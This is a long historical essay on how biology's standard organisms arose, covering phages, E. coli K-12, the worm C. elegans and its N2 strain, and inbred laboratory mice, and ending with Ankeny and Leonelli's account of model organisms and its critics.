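At Caltech in the late 1930s, the physicist Max Delbrück saw how easily one could count phages. A researcher spreads bacteria on a plate so that they grow into a lawn, then adds a few phages. Each phage multiplies and kills the bacteria around it, leaving a clear spot visible to the naked eye. Delbrück hoped that something so simple would reveal how living things reproduce, and a small group formed around him and Luria. They wanted to know how a bacterium infected by a single phage could release some 200 new ones half an hour later.

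Most researchers had isolated their own phages and bacteria. If infected cells burst after twenty minutes in one laboratory and forty in another, the cause might be the virus, the host or the experimental method. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what his colleagues called the "phage treaty". *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a National Academies Press memoir, describes it as an agreement to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, all of which infect *E. coli* B.

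Morgan's group had won converts by mailing them flies, whereas Delbrück mainly taught people in person. In 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island, which ran for 26 years and took more than 400 students. The entrance test for the first course covered exponential functions and multiplying large numbers. Of about 130 people who took the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists. It is unclear from these figures how much was due to the course and how much to the interests of the people who signed up, but the agreed system did gain trained users quickly. The laboratory's director, Milislav Demerec, himself switched from fruit flies to bacteria and phages.

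*Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* describes how Richard Epstein and Robert Edgar built a large collection of T4 mutants, with mutations that were lethal only under certain conditions, and gave them freely to other scientists. Researchers at Columbia had also shared their materials.

### The viruses that lie dormant

Phages T1 to T7 always kill the cells they infect. Many other phages can instead lie dormant inside a bacterium, which passes them on to its descendants until something reactivates them. Someone who worked only with T1 to T7 could never have seen this behavior, called lysogeny. Jules Bordet and Oskar Bail described it almost simultaneously in 1925, as a hereditary power of some bacteria to destroy others.

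Delbrück's colleagues later remembered him as a stubborn doubter of lysogeny, but the treaty doesn't explain his doubts very well, because such scepticism was already common between the wars, when everyone used different phages. Loison, Gayon and Burian (2017), in *The Contributions – and Collapse – of Lamarckian Heredity*, find that most people who studied phages had long rejected the idea that a bacterium could be lysogenic while free of active phage. Part of the reason was technical. A culture with a few hidden active phages would behave just as a lysogenic one was supposed to, and it was hard to be sure that none were there, so the question remained unsettled after twenty years of work with varied phages.

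The treaty probably kept the American group from encountering evidence that might have changed their minds. The evidence came from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, where biologists had argued about lysogeny since the 1920s. André Lwoff began studying it there in about 1949, using a different bacterium, *Bacillus megaterium*. He isolated single cells in droplets and watched them divide to check that healthy lysogenic bacteria were not releasing phages. Then, as *Lysogenic Induction* recounts, he and his colleagues exposed a lysogenic culture to ultraviolet light in 1950. Nearly all the cells burst, each releasing hundreds of phages. A few contaminating phages could hardly explain why light had this effect on a whole culture at once.

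Soon afterwards, biologists found that K-12 had been carrying a dormant phage, which they named lambda. Ultraviolet light activated it too. Delbrück himself was among the first to publish on this. Élie Wollman, who had spent two years in his laboratory, took K-12 back to Paris. François Jacob recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he and Wollman chose to work on K-12 because they could study the genetics of the bacterium, the phage and lysogeny together.

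Researchers who used only the agreed phages could not study lysogeny, because those phages were not capable of it. But Lwoff's experiment came only six years after the treaty. The loss would have been more serious if the treaty had covered everyone, but researchers in Paris were free to work on another species.

Lysogeny, formerly neglected, then made the standard phages more useful. Seymour Benzer studied T4 mutants that could multiply in strain B but not in K-12 carrying lambda. He infected B with two different mutants at once, so that their DNA could recombine, and spread the offspring on K-12. Only phages that had regained a normal gene could grow there. Sturtevant had to look at every fly, but Benzer could detect one recombinant among a million or more phages. This let him map mutations within a single gene and show that they lie in a line.

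### The lac operon

K-12's fertility also helped researchers explain how cells switch genes on and off. *E. coli* lives in the guts of mammals, which is why, Blount notes, it can digest lactose, the sugar in milk. It makes the necessary enzymes in quantity only when lactose is present. In 1961 Jacob and his colleague Jacques Monod proposed a mechanism. Three genes for using lactose lie side by side, next to a short stretch of DNA called the operator. Another gene makes a protein, the repressor, that binds to the operator and stops the cell from reading the three genes. When lactose enters the cell, a sugar made from it attaches to the repressor, which then comes off the DNA. The operator and the genes it controls are called the lac operon.

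Much of the evidence came from mutants that made the enzymes all the time. Either a broken repressor gene or a broken operator could cause this. To tell them apart, the geneticists needed cells with two copies of the region, and they could make these because F sometimes picks up nearby genes and carries them into another cell. The results for one of the enzymes look like this, where every part not mentioned works normally:

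| First copy | Second copy | Enzyme made without lactose? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken repressor gene | None | Yes |
| Broken repressor gene | Broken enzyme gene | No |
| Broken operator | Broken enzyme gene | Yes |
| Broken operator and broken enzyme gene | All parts working | No |

In the second row, the repressor gene on the second copy shuts down the enzyme gene on the first, so its product must move through the cell. The last two rows show that a broken operator affects only the genes beside it, as expected if the operator is a site on the DNA where something binds. Lambda also stays dormant through a repressor, and Jacob's experience with both systems helped him see the resemblance.

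These experiments needed a bacterium that geneticists could cross, a good supply of mutants and an enzyme that was easy to measure. By the late 1950s K-12 met all three requirements, and preparing another species to do so would have taken years.

### How little of the species one strain contains

When biologists began sequencing whole genomes, they discovered how much of *E. coli* they had not been studying. A 2002 study compared K-12 with a strain that causes food poisoning and another that infects the urinary tract, and found that the three shared only 39.2% of their genes. Blount reports that adding more strains reduced the shared portion to less than 20% of a total of more than 16,000 genes. A standard laboratory strain has about 4,000 genes, or a quarter of that total.

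The exact proportions are unreliable because they depend on the software's criteria for treating two sequences as the same gene. *PyamilySeq* (2026) compared several methods on the same 74 genomes, and the number of shared genes ranged from 357 to 2,824.

Despite its missing genes, K-12 seems to be a good guide to the basic metabolism of *E. coli*. Ardalani, Phaneuf and colleagues (2026), in *Annotating the pangenome reveals the diversity in the genetic basis for metabolic enzymes*, analysed 2,377 genomes and found more than 11,000 rare families of metabolic genes. Nearly three quarters were broken remnants of more common genes, and most of the rest did jobs that more common genes also do. Of 2,753 chemical reactions, 2,684 were present in nearly all strains and only 35 were rare. These figures may understate the species' diversity, since the researchers matched genes to reactions in existing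 models of *E. coli* and its relatives and would have missed reactions not in those models. K-12 is a much worse guide to disease, as some pathogenic strains have 1,500 more genes than laboratory strains do.

K-12 has also changed since 1922. Before laboratories could freeze bacteria, they kept them alive on agar, where mutations accumulated. The strain has lost the sugar chains that normally coat its surface, and it can no longer settle in the human gut. Browning and colleagues also found mutations in the machinery that reads genes and makes proteins, which could affect the whole cell. They argue that microbiologists favoured variants that were easy to work with and so unintentionally biased their picture of *E. coli*. Their sequences are strong evidence that the strain changed but weaker evidence of bias, because the paper does not identify a major conclusion about *E. coli* that biologists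 got wrong as a result.

### Brenner looks for an animal

Brenner had used phages and *E. coli* to help show that the genetic code is read three letters at a time. In June 1963 he wrote to Max Perutz, the head of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, that molecular biologists had solved their classical problems or would do so within a decade. He thought the field should move on to development and the nervous system, and wanted to "tame a small metazoan organism" (a multicellular animal).

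In his proposal to the Medical Research Council that October, Brenner drew an analogy with molecular genetics, which had succeeded partly because its organisms were extremely simple and researchers could handle them in large numbers. He therefore wanted the simplest animal with specialized cells, so that he could study it with the methods of microbial genetics. He proposed to identify every cell, trace its origin, find out how constant the pattern was, and then look for mutants that disturbed it.

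He had in mind a nematode worm, *C. elegans*, which met his requirements unusually well. It is about a millimetre long, small enough to slice from end to end for an electron microscope, and transparent, so biologists can watch its cells divide while it is alive. It eats bacteria on a plate. *Keeping neurons in shape with fats* (Lee and Vaughen, 2026) gives its reproductive cycle as three and a half days and its brood as about 300.

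C. elegans is also convenient to breed, because most worms are hermaphrodites that fertilize their own eggs. If a worm carries one mutant and one normal copy of a gene, a quarter of its offspring, about 75 of the 300, will inherit two mutant copies and show the recessive trait. A fly geneticist has to arrange matings between relatives to get the same result. Self-fertilization was especially valuable for studying the nervous system, because a worm too badly paralysed to mate can still have offspring. Males occur occasionally, so geneticists can also cross worms.

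Brenner built on earlier work. Ellsworth Dougherty had recommended worms of this kind to geneticists in 1948, citing their simple structure and constant cell number, and he and Victor Nigon had already described a mutant. Brenner's 1963 proposal named a close relative, *C. briggsae*. He settled on *C. elegans* after getting worms from Dougherty, so even this carefully reasoned choice depended on which worms another researcher had kept.

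### Describing a whole animal

Brenner published his first large screen in 1974. He treated worms with a chemical that causes mutations, let them reproduce for two generations and picked out descendants that looked or moved strangely. He characterized roughly 300 mutants, whose mutations fell in about 100 genes. Mutations in 77 of these genes altered the worm's movement.

John Sulston and his colleagues traced the ancestry of every cell in C. elegans by watching living embryos and larvae under the microscope and recording each division from the fertilized egg onwards. A hermaphrodite produces 1,090 body cells, of which 131 are programmed to die, leaving an adult with 959. With very few exceptions, the same divisions produce the same cells in every worm.

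Meanwhile John White, Eileen Southgate and Nichol Thomson were mapping the nervous system. They cut worms into extremely thin slices, photographed these through an electron microscope and followed each nerve fibre from one slice to the next. In 1986 they published a wiring diagram of all 302 neurons. Lee and Vaughen put the number of connections at about 7,000.

Both projects would have made little sense in an animal whose individuals differed more. The wiring diagram combines images from several worms, which is reasonable only if each neuron in one worm has a counterpart in the others. Researchers who study mutants can compare any worm, cell by cell, with a single standard lineage and identify which division went wrong.

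### What a nearly fixed lineage leaves out

Many animals develop more flexibly than C. elegans. If an experimenter removes a cell from a very early mouse embryo, the remaining cells usually make up for it and the mouse is normal. If a worm's cell is destroyed with a laser, the cells it would have produced are usually missing. An adult worm also can't replace lost body cells, because its body cells have stopped dividing. Researchers can therefore learn relatively little from the worm about how embryos correct their mistakes or how skin renews itself.

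Worm cells respond to signals from their neighbours, and a lineage can come out the same every time because the cells always receive the same signals. The best-studied example is the vulva, the opening through which the worm lays eggs. Six cells in the larva can help form it, and normally three of them do, in response to a signal from a nearby cell called the anchor cell. If an experimenter kills the anchor cell, no vulva forms. If the experimenter kills one of the three responding cells early enough, a neighbour can take its place. The anchor cell itself is one of two candidates, selected at random. Biologists couldn't learn any of this from the lineage alone and found it only by interfering with development.

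Lee and Vaughen describe touch-sensing neurons in C. elegans that readily regrow a severed fibre. This makes the worm useful for research on nerve injury, even though it cannot grow a new neuron.

The worm is most flexible in how it responds to its surroundings. If a young larva is crowded, hungry or too hot, it can turn into a dauer, a larva that doesn't feed and can survive for months. *C. elegans outside the Petri dish* (Frézal and Félix, 2015) describes this stage as central to the animal's life in the wild, where food is temporary and dauers have to find the next supply. Laboratory worms rarely need this stage because biologists give them plenty of food, which is part of why their development looks rigid.

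### The strain from Bristol

Nearly everyone who works on *C. elegans* uses a strain called N2. It comes from worms that L. N. Staniland collected in Bristol, England, probably from mushroom compost in 1951. *Whole Genome Sequencing Highlights Genetic Changes Associated with Laboratory Domestication* traces the strain from Bristol to Dougherty in California, who kept one stock in liquid and another on agar with *E. coli*, and then to Brenner in 1964. Laboratories fed the worms *E. coli* because it was already on hand, although wild worms have no special association with it.

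Unlike flies, worms survive freezing, and a frozen stock does not evolve. But the oldest frozen stock of N2 dates from 1969, when the strain had already spent eighteen years in laboratories, or hundreds and possibly thousands of generations.

The best-studied change from those generations is in *npr-1*, a gene for a receptor in the nervous system. Wild worms avoid high levels of oxygen while feeding and tend to gather in clumps. N2's version of *npr-1* suppresses this response, and N2 worms feed alone. This version probably arose in the laboratory, although the geneticists who traced the difference to *npr-1* in the late 1990s took it for natural variation between solitary and social worms. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* reports that N2's versions of *npr-1* and two other genes, *glb-5* and *nath-10*, are unique to N2 and absent from more than 200 wild strains.

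The difference affected more than behaviour. To find the genes behind natural differences, geneticists often cross N2 with a wild strain from Hawaii and breed many lines, each with a different mixture of the two genomes. If lines with N2's version of some region grow faster, a gene in that region probably affects growth. *A Variant in the Neuropeptide Receptor npr-1 is a Major Determinant of Caenorhabditis elegans Growth and Physiology* describes how this method can detect adaptations to the laboratory when researchers are looking for natural variation. The gene also affects research on ageing. In *Synergism between soluble guanylate cyclase signaling and neuropeptides extends lifespan*, N2 worms lived slightly shorter lives than worms with a mutation in *npr-1*.

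*Changes to social feeding behaviors are not sufficient for fitness gains of the Caenorhabditis elegans N2 reference strain* finds that N2's change to feeding alone does not by itself account for its reproductive advantage. The obvious explanation for the change, that feeding alone suits a worm on a plate full of bacteria, therefore seems incomplete.

Biologists were slow to notice what had happened to N2 partly because they had little to compare it with. For about a century they knew only that *C. elegans* lived in compost heaps and rich soil, where most of the worms they found were dauers. Frézal and Félix date the first extensive searches to 2000 or later. Researchers then found worms feeding and breeding in rotting fruit and stems, in populations of up to 10,000. They also found natural parasites, including a virus, which gave them a way to study immunity against infections that the worm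 encounters in the wild. In 2015 researchers still did not know which bacteria wild worms mostly eat, how the worms survive the winter or how many generations they have in a year.

In one respect, a single *C. elegans* strain represents its species better than K-12 represents *E. coli*. Two wild worms typically differ at only about one DNA letter in a thousand, whereas two *E. coli* strains can differ by more than a thousand genes. The main problem with N2 is that it is atypical of a fairly uniform species.

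### Did choosing in advance help?

Brenner's planning worked for the problems he had in mind. He checked beforehand that his animal had a nervous system, a simple pattern of development and quick genetics, so he was unlikely to find later that it lacked what he wanted to study. The phage workers had chosen their seven viruses mainly to make results comparable, and missed a whole way of life that viruses can have. But Brenner could not plan for questions he was not asking, and his planning did not stop N2 from adapting to the laboratory. His 1963 proposal also did not include RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that became one of the worm's successes.

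The historian Soraya de Chadarevian shows in *Of Worms and Programmes* (1998) that the project's aims also shifted. Brenner began with the idea that genes contain something like a computer program for building an animal. The lineage didn't reveal a simple program, since closely related cells often have different fates, but biologists kept using the worm and the maps they had made of it. Rachel Ankeny, in work on the worm before her collaboration with Leonelli, similarly regards the wiring diagram as a descriptive model, idealized from a few animals, which gives researchers a baseline for explaining behaviour but doesn't itself explain it. On both accounts, much of the worm's value came from resources that outlasted the original plan, which makes it look more like the fly and *E. coli* than Brenner's letters suggest.

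Delbrück's later career suggests that planning and organization are not always enough to make an organism standard. In the early 1950s he left phages to study how organisms sense the world. He chose *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light, to suit that problem, as Brenner would later choose the worm, and promoted it much as he had promoted phages. According to the National Academies Press memoir, eight workshops over twelve years, each about two months long, drew more than 100 people in all. But *Phycomyces* remained a specialist's organism and never made the NIH list. One likely reason is that its genetics is slow. Its sexual spores lie dormant for months, so a single cross can take longer than twenty generations of worms.

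## The inbred mouse: a standard animal made for medicine

Geneticists standardized the fruit fly for their own use, but the breeders who standardized the mouse wanted doctors to use it too. The historian Karen Rader follows their work in the United States from 1900 to 1955 in *Making Mice* (2004) and tells a shorter version in the magazine *Cabinet*. A central figure is Clarence Cook Little, a Harvard geneticist who thought cancer researchers needed mice that were as alike as possible.

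### Mice from hobbyists

Biologists first got unusual mice from fanciers, hobbyists who bred them for coat colour and showed them in competitions. In *The Mouse as a Microscope*, Telford describes how Abbie Lathrop, a breeder in Granby, Massachusetts, came to supply Harvard and other laboratories from a farm with about 10,000 mice. When she noticed skin lesions on some of the mice, she wrote to cancer researchers, including Leo Loeb. Together, she and Loeb found that cancer rates differed between strains.

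Meanwhile, Ernest Tyzzer at Harvard Medical School was transplanting tumours from mouse to mouse. Mice often rejected them unpredictably, but Japanese waltzing mice, a fancy variety that runs in circles because of an inner-ear defect, accepted tumours from each other. Little, then a graduate student under William Castle, reasoned that mice responded differently because they differed genetically. In 1909 he began mating close relatives to produce a uniform strain.

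Castle expected inbred mice to become sickly and die out. He also doubted that they could ever be genetically pure, and compared the biologist's "pure line" to the perfect circle that exists only in a mathematician's imagination.

### How brother-sister mating removes variation

A mouse has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and is heterozygous for a gene if the copies differ. Suppose a breeder crosses two strains that have different versions of a gene. All the offspring are heterozygous for that gene. The breeder then mates a brother with a sister in every generation.

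The parents of each new mouse are siblings, so its two copies of the gene come from the same two grandparents. Half the time, one copy comes from each grandparent, and the two are as likely to differ as the two copies in either parent. A quarter of the time, they come from the two separate copies in one grandparent, and are as likely to differ as those were. In the remaining quarter of cases, both descend from a single copy and must match. If *h<sub>n</sub>* is the chance that a mouse in generation *n* is heterozygous, then

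*h<sub>n</sub>* = ½*h*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + ¼*h*<sub>*n*−2</sub>

| Generation after the cross | Chance of being heterozygous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 15 | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 0.15% |

The geneticist Earl Green explains in *Breeding Systems* that breeders call a strain inbred after 20 consecutive generations of brother-sister mating. At three or four generations a year, this takes five to seven years. After the first few generations, the chance that a mouse carries two different versions of a given gene falls by about 19% with each generation.

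Chance largely determines which version of each gene an inbred strain keeps, so two strains descended from the same pair of mice will end up different. Inbreeding removes variation within each strain, but a collection of strains can still preserve much of it.

Castle was partly right on both points. Inbreeding exposes harmful recessive mutations, and Green estimated that failed attempts to inbreed mice outnumbered successes about five to one. Inbred strains are also never completely pure, because new mutations keep arising. Green warned experimenters who pool mice from several litters to check that the litters share recent ancestors. If the last common ancestors lived thirty generations ago, the mice may differ noticeably even though each litter counts as inbred.

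### Why cancer researchers wanted identical mice

Little's first successful strain was DBA, named for its coat-colour genes. Mice of an inbred strain accept tumours from each other, so researchers could keep a tumour alive for years by moving it from one mouse to the next. They could also give the same tumour to a treated group and an untreated group, and be fairly confident that any difference came from the treatment.

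Inbred strains also had characteristic rates of spontaneous cancer. According to Rader in Cabinet, about 90% of C3H mice developed breast tumours, compared with 13% of CBA mice. Out of twenty untreated C3H mice, about eighteen would get a tumour, so a treatment that prevented half of these would be easy to notice. Out of twenty CBA mice, only two or three would get one, and the same treatment might appear to do nothing.

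Mice were less useful for some of the questions fly geneticists were asking. In the early 1920s, a few years before Hermann Muller succeeded with flies, Little and Halsey Bagg tried to cause mutations in mice with X-rays. They found two variants, but at least one also appeared among the untreated mice. Snell (1975), a geneticist who worked under Little for many years, explains in his memoir of him, *Clarence Cook Little*, that Little and Bagg could not test enough mice and probably used too little radiation.

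### A laboratory that sold mice

Little became president of the University of Maine and then of the University of Michigan, and kept his mice throughout. Roscoe Jackson, the head of a Detroit car company, liked the idea of standardized animals. He and his associates pledged more than $70,000 a year for three years towards a laboratory in Bar Harbor, Maine. The stock market crashed in October 1929, just before the Jackson Laboratory opened, and most of the money stopped. The staff took up fishing, gardening and canning to feed themselves.

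The laboratory had given mice away, but in 1933 it began to sell them. Little's first catalogue listed ten stocks at ten cents a mouse plus delivery. It gave each stock's known genes, generations of inbreeding and tumour rate. The laboratory promised a refund for any mouse that arrived dead. In 1937 Little told Congress that inbred mice could speed up cancer research, and the new National Cancer Institute soon subsidized their production. The laboratory produced 110,000 mice in 1939 and sold more than 250,000 in 1953. By 2015 its annual budget was about $250 million, and NHPR (2015) reported that mouse sales covered about half of it.

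Rader argues in Cabinet that the market changed what counted as a suitable mouse. Little had originally bred inbred mice to study the genetics of cancer, but his staff now developed strains with predictable tumour rates that they did not need for their own work. In her view, the mouse's suitability for research was "not pre-determined, but engineered". Telford goes further and calls the laboratory's original research mission a casualty of the switch to sales. This seems too strong, because nearly all the other investigators were studying breast tumours when Snell arrived in 1935, and his own work on transplants lasted almost thirty years.

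C57BL, or "black" mice, eventually became the dominant strain, especially its branch C57BL/6. Accounts differ on where it began. Telford places its origin at Harvard and Rader at Michigan, while Snell says Little started it at Cold Spring Harbor, where he worked from 1918 to the early 1920s. The strain also descended from Lathrop's mice, and the laboratory promoted it as a low-cancer strain to compare with DBA. By 1975, researchers were using more than a million C57BL mice a year.

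### Why mice were sold and flies were swapped

Kohler links the sale of medicine's standard mammals to the power of the profession, but only in a single sentence that cites a history of the Wistar rat. The mouse only partly supports this link. Little's need for money best explains why sales began when they did. Mice also cost much more than flies to house and feed, so they were harder to give away in large numbers. But Little's customers mattered too. Kohler notes that fly geneticists generally did not accept cash from each other, but came to accept it for classroom stocks because teachers had nothing to offer in exchange. Many medical researchers likewise had no new strains to send back, since they used up their mice in experiments.

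People who bred mice for research shared them. According to the Cancer Research Institute, the geneticist Leonell Strong made C3H by crossing one of his own mice with DBA mice that Little had given to someone else. When a forest fire destroyed most of the Jackson Laboratory in 1947, laboratories around the world sent back mice of the strains it had lost. Mouse breeders seem to have shared their animals much as fly breeders did, and the market developed mainly to serve people who were not breeders.

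### How grafts revealed the genes behind rejection

The discovery of histocompatibility genes, which determine whether an animal rejects a transplant, is the best example of what inbred mice made possible. A mouse accepts a graft if it has every version of these genes that the graft has, and otherwise its immune system treats the graft as foreign.

This rule predicts which mice will accept grafts after breeders cross two inbred strains, A and B. The offspring have both strains' versions of every gene, so they accept grafts from either parent. If the strains differ in one histocompatibility gene and these offspring mate with each other, a quarter of the next generation will have only B's version and reject a graft from A, while the other three quarters will accept it. If the strains differ in *n* such genes that are inherited independently, the share that accepts the graft is (3/4)<sup>*n*</sup>.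 If the first-generation offspring mate with strain B instead, the share is (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Snell and Stimpfling's *Genetics of Tissue Transplantation* compares these formulas with an experiment that Arthur Cloudman published in 1932. Cloudman crossed strain A with DBA and implanted a tumour from strain A.

| Mice | Tumour grew in | Share | Predicted for four genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 92 of 92 | 100% | 100% |
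| Second generation | 60 of 219 | 27% | 32% |
| First generation crossed with DBA | 10 of 116 | 9% | 6% |

Four genes fit the results fairly well. But when other researchers grafted skin between a different pair of strains, only 3 of 120 second-generation mice accepted it, which suggests about thirteen genes. The estimates may differ because the strains did, and because a fast-growing tumour can overwhelm a weak immune response that would destroy skin. The ratios were good evidence that several genes were involved, but researchers could not use them to identify any of those genes.

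In 1944 Snell planned a way to isolate the genes one at a time:

1. Cross strain A with another strain, B, and mate the offspring with each other.
2. Implant a tumour from strain A in the next generation. Mice that survive should have only B's version of at least one histocompatibility gene.
3. Mate a survivor with strain A, mate the offspring with each other, and repeat the test.

Each mating with strain A halves the share of genes from B, while the tumour kills mice that lack B's protective version of one gene. After fourteen generations, seven of which involve mating with strain A, less than 1% of B's genes should remain, apart from those close to the protective gene. The result is a congenic strain, almost identical to A except for one short piece of chromosome. If its mice reject a graft from A, the cause is probably in that piece.

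The 1947 fire destroyed Snell's first set of crosses, and he started again in 1948 with mice that other laboratories had returned. In *Congenic Resistant Strains of Mice*, he recalls starting 125 lines and carrying 27 far enough to identify the gene. In 22 of those, the gene was in the same place, which geneticists call H-2.

Peter Gorer, a pathologist in London, had already found H-2 by discovering a substance on red blood cells that mice inherited together with resistance to a tumour. When he visited Bar Harbor, he tested blood from mice that Snell was using in a separate set of crosses. In his Nobel lecture, *Studies in Histocompatibility*, Snell (1980) reports that the blood and tumour tests agreed in 32 of 34 mice, and the two men concluded that they were studying the same gene.

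Snell's figure of 22 out of 27 probably exaggerates the importance of H-2, because he lost many lines with weaker barriers when the tumour killed every mouse. Skin grafts gave better evidence. They lasted a median of 9 days in one comparison between strains that differed at H-2, but 127 days when the strains differed at another gene, H-4.

H-2 turned out to be a cluster of genes with a large role in immunity. Any two mice from an ordinary population would have differed in many of these genes, so it would have been very hard to tell which gene had caused a rejection. The French immunologist Jean Dausset recognized a similar cluster in humans, now called HLA, which doctors use to match organ donors with patients. Yunis's *D. Bernard Amos* describes the work on H-2 and HLA as fundamental to the development of clinical transplantation.

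Inbred mice were a poor guide to how varied the H-2 genes are. By 1980 researchers had found 37 combinations of these genes in inbred strains, and the immunologist Jan Klein had found another 34 in wild mice. Klein estimated that two of the genes had at least 200 versions each.

### Engineered mutations

In the late 1980s, geneticists learned to alter a chosen gene in a mouse embryo's stem cells and breed mice from them. Most of the early cells came from a family of strains called 129, but researchers often moved the mutation into the C57BL/6 strain by repeated crosses, to compare the mutants with mice they already knew well. The 129 genes close to the mutation tend to come with it, and researchers can mistake their effects for those of the mutation. One branch of 129 had also accidentally interbred with an unknown strain in about 1978, so it mattered which 129 cells a laboratory had used.

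According to The Jackson Laboratory's *George Snell's Nobel-winning work*, geneticists can use the gene-editing method CRISPR to alter a mouse gene in a single generation. They could in principle use many more strains, but they can interpret a new mutant only by comparing it with unaltered mice of the same strain. C57BL/6 has an especially large body of earlier results, as well as the reference genome that geneticists published in 2002. Each new C57BL/6 mutant adds to those results and gives the next researcher another reason to choose the strain.

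The Jackson Laboratory now keeps about 13,000 strains, according to Telford. Many of them are standard strains with one or a few altered genes, so the total is a poor measure of genetic diversity.

### Could inbred mice stand for people?

At first, many cancer researchers doubted that mice could reveal anything about human cancer. In May 1913 Maud Slye, a pathologist at the University of Chicago, presented family records of mice with cancer and argued that susceptibility was hereditary. Genetics Unzipped's *Storm driven Maud Slye and her dancing mice* reports that many in the audience rejected her conclusion because they did not think it applied to humans. Slye eventually decided that cancer was a simple recessive trait and called for a bureau of human records to help breed it out of people.

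Little agreed with Slye that mice were relevant to human cancer. In a 1916 article he argued that people and mice both inherit hair and eye colour, so there was little reason to think cancer was different. The analogy makes it plausible that heredity affects cancer in both species, but does not show that the same genes are involved or matter equally. But Little rejected Slye's simple rule, and according to Time's *Mouse Matching* he considered her claims "pure poppycock".

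Inbred strains gave good evidence that breast cancer in mice was not a simple recessive trait. If it were, crossing a high-cancer strain with a low-cancer one would have produced healthy offspring, whichever strain the mother came from. At the Jackson Laboratory, the offspring's cancer rate instead followed the mother's strain. The staff traced this effect to something in the milk by having females of one strain nurse the young of another. Other laboratories later showed that it was a virus.

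Another objection was that people are far more varied than inbred mice. Little treated variety mainly as a source of error, and argued in 1931 that earlier experiments were full of statistical artefacts because researchers had used genetically mixed mice. His argument is strong for testing whether a gene or treatment has any effect, since an effect is easier to detect when the animals are otherwise alike, but weak for estimating how many people a treatment would help. Testing a hundred mice of one strain is genetically almost like testing one mouse a hundred times, and that mouse might be unusually sensitive or insensitive to a drug. Testing several strains, which Little's catalogue made possible, reduces this risk but costs more.

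In 1954 Anne McLaren and Donald Michie questioned whether inbred mice were uniform in practice. When they gave mice a sedative, the inbred ones took very different lengths of time to succumb, according to The New Yorker's *The Case for Free-Range Lab Mice*. First-generation hybrids between two inbred strains varied less, probably because inbreeding leaves animals less able to compensate for small differences in their surroundings. These hybrids are genetically as uniform as their parents, so breeders could use them without giving up standardization. Green recommended them for experiments that needed uniform animals, and noted that they were usually hardier and lived longer. They cannot replace inbred strains altogether, because their own offspring vary.

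### What the standard mouse left out

Laboratory strains contain only a small part of the variation found in mice. Scudellari's *What lab mice are made of* reports on a genetic survey of 100 inbred strains, which found that most classical strains have limited diversity and descend overwhelmingly from one kind of house mouse. Researchers who compare all the classical strains are therefore still comparing close relatives. Strains bred more recently from wild mice supply some of the missing variation.

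Laboratory conditions leave out much of what a wild mouse encounters, including predators, changes of season and periods of hunger. Slate's *The Mouse Trap* (2011) describes an argument by the neuroscientist Mark Mattson and his colleagues that unlimited food makes standard laboratory mice and rats insulin-resistant, hypertensive and short-lived. If so, a drug might seem to prolong life when it only offsets the effects of overfeeding. Laboratories could address this problem by feeding the same strains less, since inbreeding does not cause it.

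Some common human diseases are rare in laboratory mice. Time's *Cancer by Inheritance* reports that Slye had found only about 25 intestinal tumours in about 15,000 mice with cancer, although the digestive tract was then the most common site of cancer in people. She suspected that their diet of bread, milk, hay and bird seed was the reason, and started to vary it. Her mice were not Little's inbred strains, so his choice of strains can't explain this gap. The choice matters more for breast cancer, which is common in C3H and rare in C57BL. Someone who studied only C57BL would seldom see the disease arise, but could order C3H from the same catalogue.

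## Ankeny and Leonelli's account of model organisms and its critics

The fly, the bacterium, the worm and the mouse became standard by different routes, but Ankeny and Leonelli argue that each model organism had a community of researchers who built up the tools, habits and funding needed to use it as a reference for the rest of biology. They made this argument in their 2011 paper and expanded it in their 2020 book. The biologist Jessica Bolker, who has criticized the choice of standard animals since 1995, thinks they explain why biologists trust these organisms but not whether that trust is justified.

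### How a species becomes a point of reference

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers use a model organism to study many processes (its targets) and expect the findings to hold in many other species (its scope).
2. Wild organisms do not come with this power. Researchers create it by standardizing strains and laboratory conditions, and by setting up stock centres, databases and rules for sharing.
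3. These things work only in combination, along with shared ideas and steady money. Ankeny and Leonelli call the whole combination a repertoire, meaning a way of doing research that others can repeat.
4. A species therefore becomes standard because its supporters made it a point of reference that other biologists could hardly avoid, and not because it was objectively the best one to study.

An obvious objection to the first step is that most worm researchers study one narrow problem, just as a frog physiologist does. Ankeny and Leonelli reply that the difference lies in how the community prepares the animal. Worm researchers standardized the worm and collected information about all its traits so that others could use it for many purposes.

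Researchers can standardize a species and still use more than one strain. Much fly research compares two strains, Canton-S and Oregon-R, and *Arabidopsis* researchers compare the Columbia strain with several others. Ankeny and Leonelli conclude that research on model organisms is still comparative, but within narrow limits.

The rules for sharing resemble those of Morgan's fly group. Worm researchers circulated unpublished results in a newsletter and published a handbook under the name "the Worm Community". *Arabidopsis* researchers had the motto "share and survive", a play on "publish or perish". As these communities grew to thousands of people, databases largely replaced newsletters and personal contacts, so biologists could find out which mutants existed without knowing the right people.

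The closure of some fly stock centres in the 1990s, for lack of money, shows how stock centres, databases and free sharing depend on each other. Fly researchers lobbied for help, two US funding agencies jointly rescued one centre, and it began to charge its users. Without such centres, each laboratory would have to pay to maintain and mail its own stocks, which would make free sharing expensive. A database entry about a mutant is also much less useful if nobody can supply the mutant.

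Once the fly, the worm and *Arabidopsis* had repertoires, biologists working on other organisms could copy them. The people who promoted the zebrafish around 1990 had watched how worm and *Arabidopsis* researchers organized themselves, and they planned their own field around the same components.

The fourth step is the most contentious. No species is best for every purpose, so none was "objectively best", but it is harder to show that organization mattered more than biology. Researchers had long used chickens and the frog *Xenopus*, whose embryos are easy to study, but complicated genetics held both back, according to Ankeny and Leonelli. Delbrück's fungus *Phycomyces* probably failed for a similar reason. Organization seems to have decided only between species whose biology was already suitable.

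The mouse is the most common animal in research on human disease, but Ankeny and Leonelli say that it lacks much of the repertoire. Mouse researchers have no unified community and few central resources, suppliers sell many of the strains, and competing companies and institutions restrict access to data. A species can evidently dominate a field without the full repertoire. In 2011 Ankeny and Leonelli were also unsure whether *E. coli* was a model organism. Their account fits the worm and *Arabidopsis* very well, but it is probably best read as describing one successful way to organize biology, not the only way for a species to become standard.

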